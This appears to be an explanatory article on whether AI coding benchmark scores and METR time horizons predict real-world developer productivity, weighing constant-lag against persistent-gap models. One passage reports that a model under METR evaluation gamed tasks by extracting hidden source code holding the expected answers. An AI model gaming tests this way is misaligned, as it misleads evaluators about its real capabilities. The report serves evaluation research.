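# Constant-lag and persistent-gap models of how AI coding benchmark scores translate into real-world productivity

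## Benchmark scores, time horizons and developer speedup

AI systems that write software do much better on benchmarks than their effect on working programmers would suggest. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, usually graded by a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Benchmark scores have risen quickly since 2024. Studies of whether the same systems help people finish real work sooner take longer and cost more, and their results have been less favorable.

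The mismatch between benchmark scores and productivity became apparent in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real bug reports, at 55% around the end of 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model at 71.7%. Yet when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The models have changed a great deal since then, but the mismatch remains. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

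Explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness fall into two types. In a constant-lag model, usefulness today equals what benchmark scores indicated a fixed time ago, so it will reach the level indicated by today's scores after the same delay. In a persistent-gap model, usefulness grows more slowly than scores or levels off below them, so waiting does not close the gap.

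### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each problem starts from a GitHub issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that a developer later fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch (a set of edits to the files) without seeing the tests used to grade it. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the grader runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set already passed and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The problem counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes.

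In one well-specified problem, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that it now returns that expression. Many problems in the original 2023 SWE-bench were less well specified. In one, the reported issue was that a setting called "copy" had no effect, but passing the hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the AI system could not read.

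To weed out such cases, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 problems, with three developers reviewing each one. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and the final benchmark has 500. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the old set and 33.2% on the new one. Most of the problems are small. The reviewers judged that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Even a perfect score would therefore mostly be evidence of skill at short repairs to code that already works.

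### How METR computes a time horizon

Benchmark scores expressed as percentages cannot exceed 100, and they don't show how large a task an AI can handle. METR instead measures tasks by human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

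METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task, normally six times, and an automated grader marks the results. Finally METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve for a given AI as

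log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects how capable the AI is, and β sets how quickly the AI's odds fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), since log(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39.

METR's first time-horizon figures for GPT-5, relayed on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between the two implies a β of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The half-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation,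 but it shows how much longer a headline horizon can be than the tasks a person could hand over without checking.

The horizon measures task difficulty, but it is often mistaken for the time an agent spends working. An agent that completes a two-hour task typically does so several times faster than a human. Another common mistake is to assume that a two-hour horizon means a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

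Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR's contractors start each task unfamiliar with the code, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker. So an eight-hour horizon is less than a day of an experienced employee's work, even before accounting for METR's tasks having clearer instructions and success criteria than most jobs.

### Scores and horizons since 2024

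The scores below come from OpenAI and Epoch AI. The time horizons through the end of 2025 come from METR's early 2026 update, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Period | SWE-bench Verified score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 5 minutes (3–10 minutes), GPT-4o |
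| Turn of 2025 | 55.0%, then 71.7% with o3 | 1 hour (0.5–1.8 hours), Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| April 2025 | – | 2 hours (1.2–3.4), o3 |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 3.6 hours (2–8), GPT-5 |
| End of 2025 | 80.9% | 5.3 hours (2.8–12), Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI stops reporting it | about 12 hours (5.3–66), Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR has published several doubling times for the time horizon. The first, in March 2025, was 196 days (about 7 months) for models from 2019 onwards. The enlarged task set gave 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by factors of roughly 3.6, 7 and 17 per year, respectively.

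Some of the acceleration in this sequence is probably real, but METR also changed what it was measuring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a clear speed-up in several measures, which seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch cautions that progress on tasks with hard-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. METR's older task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, so a good part of the drop to 131 came with the new tasks and a slightly different list of models. The step from 131 to 89 days is better evidence of acceleration because both figures come from the same tasks and only the starting date differs, though the later start leaves fewer models to fit.

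METR's time horizon trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person differs from another. This uncertainty is greatest for the longest tasks. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on 5 of them and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take humans far longer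 and tasks that are more open-ended in its November 2026 update, and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

The time-horizon scale also has a problem at the low end. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls between 2 and 30 minutes.

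Cheating by models has more recently made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

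### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative

By the second half of 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly. It gained six points in six months to reach 80.9%, while the median participant in a forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed had expected 88% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to two faults in the benchmark, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

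One problem is that the tests reject some correct answers. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that no one could guess from the issue. In one case, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for more than the issue describes, such as those for a SymPy problem that cover three bugs when the issue describes only one.

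OpenAI picked these 138 problems because a strong model struggled with them, so their flaw rate does not apply to the other 362. Still, the 59.4% that were flawed amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem except those would score about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

The other fault is contamination, since the issues and their fixes are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, a test required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a problem's description and exact fix from its identification number alone.

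Epoch AI doubts that flawed questions had capped the score at around 80%. It cites other analyses that put the error rate at 5 to 10%, and its own runs, in which the models together solved 87% of the problems. Contamination could explain part of that disagreement, since a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that is unfair to other models. Either way, the last few points are a poor measure of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination rarer and milder. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

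This means that, from late 2025 on, anyone trying to estimate a lag between scores and usefulness can't use the most familiar measure. They have to use time horizons and combined indices such as the ECI instead, with the wide error bars described above.

### Scores, uplift and the pace of progress

People discussing how much AI helps often conflate four quantities. Benchmark scores and time horizons both describe what an AI system does alone on tasks chosen in advance. No human works with the system, so a score gives no direct information about how fast anyone works.

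Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a stated kind of work, so at 2x the work takes half the time. Coding uplift covers writing and changing software, while research uplift covers a researcher's whole job, including choosing what to try and interpreting results. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI doubles the speed of that half, the same work takes three quarters of a week, which is a research uplift of 1.33x. Even if the coding took no time, the research uplift would be only 2x, unless the researcher changed how they worked.

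Raw output is a poor measure of either kind of uplift because researchers change how they work. When a task takes less effort, people do more of it, including versions that were not worth the trouble before. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that this implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers. That uplift is large, but well below the 8x increase in merged code.

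Direct measurements of research uplift are rare. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. This was a pilot on a single task. Because both groups had AI, it measured the gain from one model to another but did not measure how much faster either group was than people working unaided.

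The fourth quantity is the overall pace of AI progress, meaning how much more capable the best systems become in a year, whatever the cause. METR tried to estimate it from inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3x to 3x, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

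A doubled pace of progress differs from a 2x research uplift, though people call both "2x" in conversation. A company could double every researcher's speed and still wait just as long for experiments to finish on the same computers. It could also progress faster without any uplift by buying more computers.

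## The case that usefulness follows scores after a stable delay

If usefulness lags benchmark scores by a constant one year, today's scores would predict how useful AI systems will be in late 2027. The argument for such a delay is roughly that one broad capability drives both benchmark scores and performance on real work, so the two rise together. On this view, much of the remaining gap between them exists because people and companies need time to adapt to each model. Electricity and computers also raised productivity only after a delay, and forecasters who discounted the benchmark trend have had to revise their forecasts upwards.

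### One capability behind many scores

Benchmarks on different subjects tend to rank AI systems in similar orders. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model's mathematics scores are a good guide to its coding scores. The constant-lag model extends this pattern to people's jobs by treating them as another benchmark, harder than the rest.

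The ECI assumes outright that a single capability exists. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which models the score of an AI model m on a benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gives one capability number per model. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

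Ho and colleagues represent a model's capability with a single number for simplicity, though they concede that no single number can capture what a model can do. It still predicts METR's time horizon fairly well. They used about 60% of the models to fit a line from this number to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the others. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Individual benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. This is decent evidence of a broad capability that extends to longer software tasks. But METR's tasks are themselves a benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the same capability extends to people's jobs.

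Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. METR's horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. The agreement may be weaker among models of similar age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four older benchmarks period by period. A single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence that the general factor is weakening, because the later group had only four models and they scored close to the maximum on some of the tests, which leaves little variation to explain.

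A more serious problem is that scores could rise together without any common cause inside the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark data look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch found one hint of the contingent one. After removing the general factor, which accounts for about half the variance, it found a smaller factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models high on this factor do well at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known priorities.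 Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence for the contingent world.

The constant-lag model depends on something close to the deep world. AI developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can grade, but much of a software job can't be graded this way. In a contingent world, performance on that part of the job would improve only as fast as AI developers found ways to train for it.

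If one capability drove all progress, different abilities should also have sped up together when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. By contrast, METR's original time-horizon paper found similar rates of progress on its messier and tidier tasks.

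Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and field performance would leave the length of the delay open. Here is an invented example in which the benchmark horizon quadruples every year, as it had for some years before, while the field horizon only doubles:

| | Benchmark horizon | Field horizon | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 6x | 1.3 years |
| In one year | 4 hours | 20 minutes | 12x | 1.8 years |
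| In two years | 16 hours | 40 minutes | 24x | 2.3 years |

The logarithms of the two horizons have a correlation of exactly 1, yet the delay grows by six months every year. This is a persistent-gap case, and no correlation across models could distinguish it from a constant-lag one. That requires measuring the field horizon at several dates.

### Adapting to each model

A benchmark gives an AI model its task and tools in a standard form, but at work somebody has to provide instructions, access to the company's code and documents, and a way to run its code and check the results. People also have to learn which jobs to hand over. All this takes time after each release, which explains much of the delay under the constant-lag model.

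METR's own interpretation of an unfavorable result supports this view. METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR cautioned that this did not show a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the patch after review. METR thought better prompting and elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) would likely fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. This is an informed guess, since METR did not rerun the agents with better instructions, but it is plausible because maintainers can write down a project's conventions once and give them to every later model.

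The same goes for other knowledge that an experienced employee has and a model lacks, such as why a piece of code was written the way it was, or which customer depends on it. Some of this has never been written down, and a company may not start the slow work of recording it until a model is good enough to use it.

Larger gains could come from organizing many agents into teams, which requires no change to the underlying model. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, notes that a one-hour bug fix is nearly impossible to split among several workers, while a month-long project splits fairly well if someone writes a design document and divides the work into tickets. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, teams of them, some planning and others executing, might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project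 cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can do tedious work, so they can keep far more documentation than human teams do, and people have started experimenting with such setups.

Adaptation probably explains part of the shortfall, but it's less clear whether it produces a constant delay. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a team that needs six months to get the most out of a model would be two releases behind by the time it finished learning the first. If most of what the team learned still applied to the new models, the delay could hold steady. It could shrink if newer models needed less help, perhaps because they pick up a project's conventions from the code. Or it could grow if each generation changed the job so much, from accepting suggestions to delegating tasks to supervising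 a dozen agents, that old habits got in the way. There's no obvious reason to expect these effects to roughly cancel out, as they would have to for the delay to stay constant.

The common-capability and adaptation arguments also imply different delays when progress speeds up. If field tasks are as hard as benchmark tasks ten times as long, models can do them once the benchmark horizon has grown tenfold. That takes about 21 months at the 196-day doubling time METR found for models since 2019, but only about 10 months at the 89 days it found for models since 2024. If the delay instead comes from the time people need to learn, faster progress in models does not shorten it. A one-year delay would stay at one year, and the ratio of benchmark horizon to field horizon would grow from 3.6 to 17. A delay that stays stable through an acceleration therefore has to come mainly from human adaptation,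 which makes the adaptation premise the more important of the two.

### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that raised productivity only after a long delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity and found a precedent in American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, when electric motors supplied more than half.

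Factory layout explains much of that delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts drove each machine from it. The machines had to be near the shaft, and the whole shaft turned even if only a few were in use. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy and changed little else. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, so owners whose existing factories still worked had good reason to wait.

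Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect on productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also invest in things that the statistics mostly miss, such as new procedures and staff training. For example, a team of programmers might spend a fifth of its time for six months writing tests, documenting its code and building tools for AI agents. It would ship about a fifth less software, so its measured productivity would fall, even though it was working as hard as before and had built something valuable. Later, the tests and tools would help the team ship more. Measured productivity would then rise too much, because the statistics don't count the tests and tools as an input. This dip and later rise give the curve its J shape. After counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software,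 the economists estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

Much of this applies to AI coding tools. Adding a chatbot to an unchanged workflow resembles putting an electric motor on the old shaft, and a trial lasting a few weeks will capture the effort of learning and preparation but miss most of the later benefit. This is a good reason not to generalize METR's early-2025 slowdown result to all AI coding tools.

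The forty years that electricity took can't be used to estimate the delay for AI, or to judge whether it should be the same for every model. Factory owners were waiting for buildings to wear out, while a software team can change its workflow in weeks. Electric motors also improved more slowly than AI models do, so factories had decades to adapt to more or less the same machine.

More fundamentally, the delay with electricity was entirely about adoption. Nobody doubted that an electric motor could turn a lathe, whereas people disagree about whether AI models can do the harder parts of the job at all. Economists also study electricity and computers partly because they eventually raised productivity. A dip in productivity looks the same while it lasts whether or not a rise will follow, so a believer in the J-curve could explain away disappointing results for years.

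### Forecasts that fell behind

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are the clearest case of a careful forecaster underestimating benchmark progress. On January 14, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the trend might have sped up, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

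On March 5, Cotra wrote that her January forecast already looked much too conservative. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally because its error bars were enormous, and relied more on the individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results had flaws. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in ten months means doubling about every 3.3 months, compared with the five to six months implied by her January median.

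METR's later measurements fit the January forecast better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's January median and well short of 100 hours, though the comparison is loose because her revised guess was about tasks like those in the old set. Progress did speed up, with horizons now doubling about every 3.6 months, but the jump in February made the year look more extreme than results on METR's newer tasks suggest.

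Cotra's error was about how fast benchmark performance would improve, so it is weak evidence about whether usefulness follows. She forecasts the two separately. Between January and March, her guess for the horizon more than quadrupled, while her probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026 stayed at about 10%. She thought research judgment and creativity still lagged behind.

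Revenue is somewhat closer to usefulness, since customers are paying for the product. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark but much too low on revenue. She expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. If benchmark scores were rising quickly while real-world value stalled, one would expect the opposite pattern. But revenue can also grow because companies are experimenting, so it is only indirect evidence of productivity.

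Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another forecast that proved too low. Its author had expected horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates that they are around 20 times as long. This supports the view that people underestimate AI, but it complicates the common-capability argument. The same post estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are shorter than on METR's tasks, so one model's horizons can differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on the kind of software work.

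The revisions of November 2026 are more relevant, because they followed METR's assessment of actual research work at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized, and was improving faster. Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier pace with AI as the plausible cause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI 2027 team had also moved its forecasts earlier. All these forecasters were responding to the same heavily redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

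Data from other companies look less favorable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80% time horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times those Google measured, and that the gap was growing. Under a constant-lag model with a doubling time of 89 to 131 days, those ratios correspond to a delay of roughly 15 to 23 months. That would be a long delay, though far shorter than electricity's, and a single ratio is not enough to establish whether it is stable.

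## The case that the gap stays open or widens

Naam's ratios could come from a long delay or from a lasting gap. People who expect a lasting gap give four main reasons. Benchmarks leave out work that a program can't grade. AI developers train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Real code has to meet unwritten requirements. A person still has to check the result and take responsibility for it.

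These reasons support claims of different strength. In the weak form of the persistent-gap model, usefulness stays a fixed distance behind scores. In the middle form it grows more slowly than they do, and in the strong form it reaches a ceiling. If B is the benchmark horizon and F the field horizon, one formula covers the weak and middle forms:

F = k · B^r

Here k sets the size of the gap at the start, and r is the share of each benchmark doubling that carries over to real work. The weak form has r = 1, the middle form has r between 0 and 1, and the strong form puts a maximum on F. In this invented example, all three start with a field horizon of one hour:

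| Benchmark horizon | Weak (r = 1) | Middle (r = 0.5) | Strong (ceiling of 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 3.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |

The weak form of this case, in which the gap stays open but doesn't widen, is almost the same as the constant-lag model. As long as benchmark horizons double at a steady rate, a fixed tenfold gap equals a fixed delay of about 3.3 doublings. So it matters a lot whether a mechanism makes the gap grow or only explains why it exists.

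### Selection: work that a program can't grade

A benchmark task needs clear instructions and a program that can grade the answer. Fixing a rounding error in a payment system meets these requirements, but splitting the system into smaller services usually doesn't, because a good split lets people change the system easily two years later, and no test can check that when the work is finished.

In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, Google software engineer Satish Chandra points out that code review, debugging and code transformation have no widely adopted benchmarks. Chandra suspects that machine-learning researchers and software engineers want different things from benchmarks. Researchers prefer large, automatically scored sets that show whether a model is improving, while engineers need tasks close to a particular product, which are expensive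 to collect and sometimes need a person to score them.

Making benchmark tasks more realistic only partly helps. For GDPval, OpenAI had hundreds of experts write tasks from real jobs. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the whole approach of predicting job automation from benchmarks flawed and compares it to searching under a streetlight.

Selection supports the middle form because the share of work that benchmarks leave out probably grows with task length. If that share were constant, selection would support only the weak form. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about METR's benchmark, notes that most tasks taking people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, so long benchmark tasks become less valid even as they become much harder to build. A ten-minute bug fix in a benchmark is much like one at work, but few 100-hour jobs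 resemble a 100-hour benchmark task, which one person could do alone from a written brief.

The best reply is that people can often find ways to check work that couldn't be checked before. A team splitting up the payment system could replay a year of recorded transactions through the old and new versions and compare the results. That wouldn't test whether the split was wise, but it would let an agent do most of the labor unsupervised. The incentive to build such checks is large. Redwood Research thinks horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks could plausibly be well over 100 times those on METR's tasks, though its central estimate is 20 times. However, results on checkable tasks are a poor guide to performance on work for which nobody can build a check.

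### "Task unrealism" in METR's graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar criticism of time horizons under the heading "task unrealism". It starts from five differences that METR listed between its own tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, and the agent never has to deal with other agents. Few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Moving a live customer database to a new format differs in nearly all of these ways, because colleagues keep editing the code, customers keep adding records, and one wrong command can destroy data.

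METR turned such differences into 16 messiness factors and scored its tasks on them. In the original 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. That figure is now very old. It also measures the level of performance, and METR found similar rates of progress on messier and tidier tasks, so the figure supports the weak form but not the middle one. But even METR's messier tasks had automatic graders, so the results can't settle how fast models are improving at even messier work.

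Witkin's other main objection is to the human completion times. On issues from METR's own codebase, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If contractors are too slow on long tasks but not on short ones, the true horizon has grown more slowly than METR's graph shows.

How much more slowly the true time horizon grows depends on the range of task lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose contractors took five times too long on the longest tasks and the right time on the shortest. Then 2.3 of those doublings come from the error, and the true doubling time is about a fifth longer than the measured one. METR (2026), replying to critics of its time-horizon paper, likewise argued that errors of this kind wouldn't change the long-run trend much.

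The same error would affect the recent trend more, because going from GPT-4o's 5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes only 7.2 doublings. Over that range, it would make the doubling time nearly 50% longer. The METR author concedes that the shortage of human completion times for long tasks could also have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Witkin goes too far in claiming that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph, given how well the long-run slope holds up. A commenter under the essay made the more useful suggestion that critics write down which tasks they expect the trend to fail on and then test them.

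### Optimization: training towards the benchmark

Benchmark scores influence which model people buy, so model developers have good reason to improve them. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that scores therefore rise faster than real-world outcomes. Part of the reason is contamination like that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Model developers also study what makes benchmark tasks hard. If SWE-bench problems often require understanding test fixtures (the prepared data that tests run on), they will collect training data full of fixtures. The model also gets practice at the format of one issue and one patch, which may help less when it is asked to build a feature from three internal libraries following the team's conventions.

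Current training methods extend this well beyond any single benchmark. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that pass. Any task with an automatic grader can therefore serve as training material. METR's author concludes that to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, a benchmark would need more realistic tasks than the AI companies' own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

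This is the main support for the middle form. If a fifth of every gain is specific to gradable tasks, r is 0.8. Ten doublings of the benchmark horizon then produce only eight doublings of the field horizon, so the ratio between the two grows fourfold.

The evidence that the gap will stay open or widen is suggestive. Chandra notes that models did far worse on SWE-bench-Live, which uses problems from after their training, than on the original benchmark. Memorized answers to the original could explain this without any difference in skill. Microsoft's post contains no measurements, and its chart of two diverging lines is only an illustration.

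There is also a decent argument against a persistent gap. Training on one benchmark may produce a model that is good only at that benchmark, but training on thousands of varied tasks could make general skill the easiest thing for the model to learn. AI companies also have a commercial reason to make their coding tools work, since customers notice when they don't. These points are a convincing answer to the worry about individual leaderboards, but less convincing about the broader divide between gradable and ungradable work, because customer complaints are slower and vaguer than test results that arrive in seconds.

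### Gaps that appear when others close

A forecaster can try to account for what benchmarks miss by listing the gaps and estimating how long each will take to close. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the technical companion to the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, does this with a method called "benchmarks-and-gaps". It first forecasts when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time from there to a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The gaps include longer tasks, larger codebases, worse feedback, and the AI's cost and speed.

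Critics replied that such lists have a bad record. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but the computers that won still lacked a great deal else. Closing one gap can also expose another. When a model can't keep track of a large codebase, that looks like the obstacle to using it on one. Once it can, a team may discover that it rewrites other teams' code without permission, which rarely happened when it was editing single files.

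A statistical version of the objection is harder to answer. Once a skill can be measured, developers can train models for it, so the remaining gaps are mostly skills that nobody can measure well. A forecaster who uses past benchmark progress to estimate how fast models will close those gaps is using the fastest-improving skills to predict slower ones.

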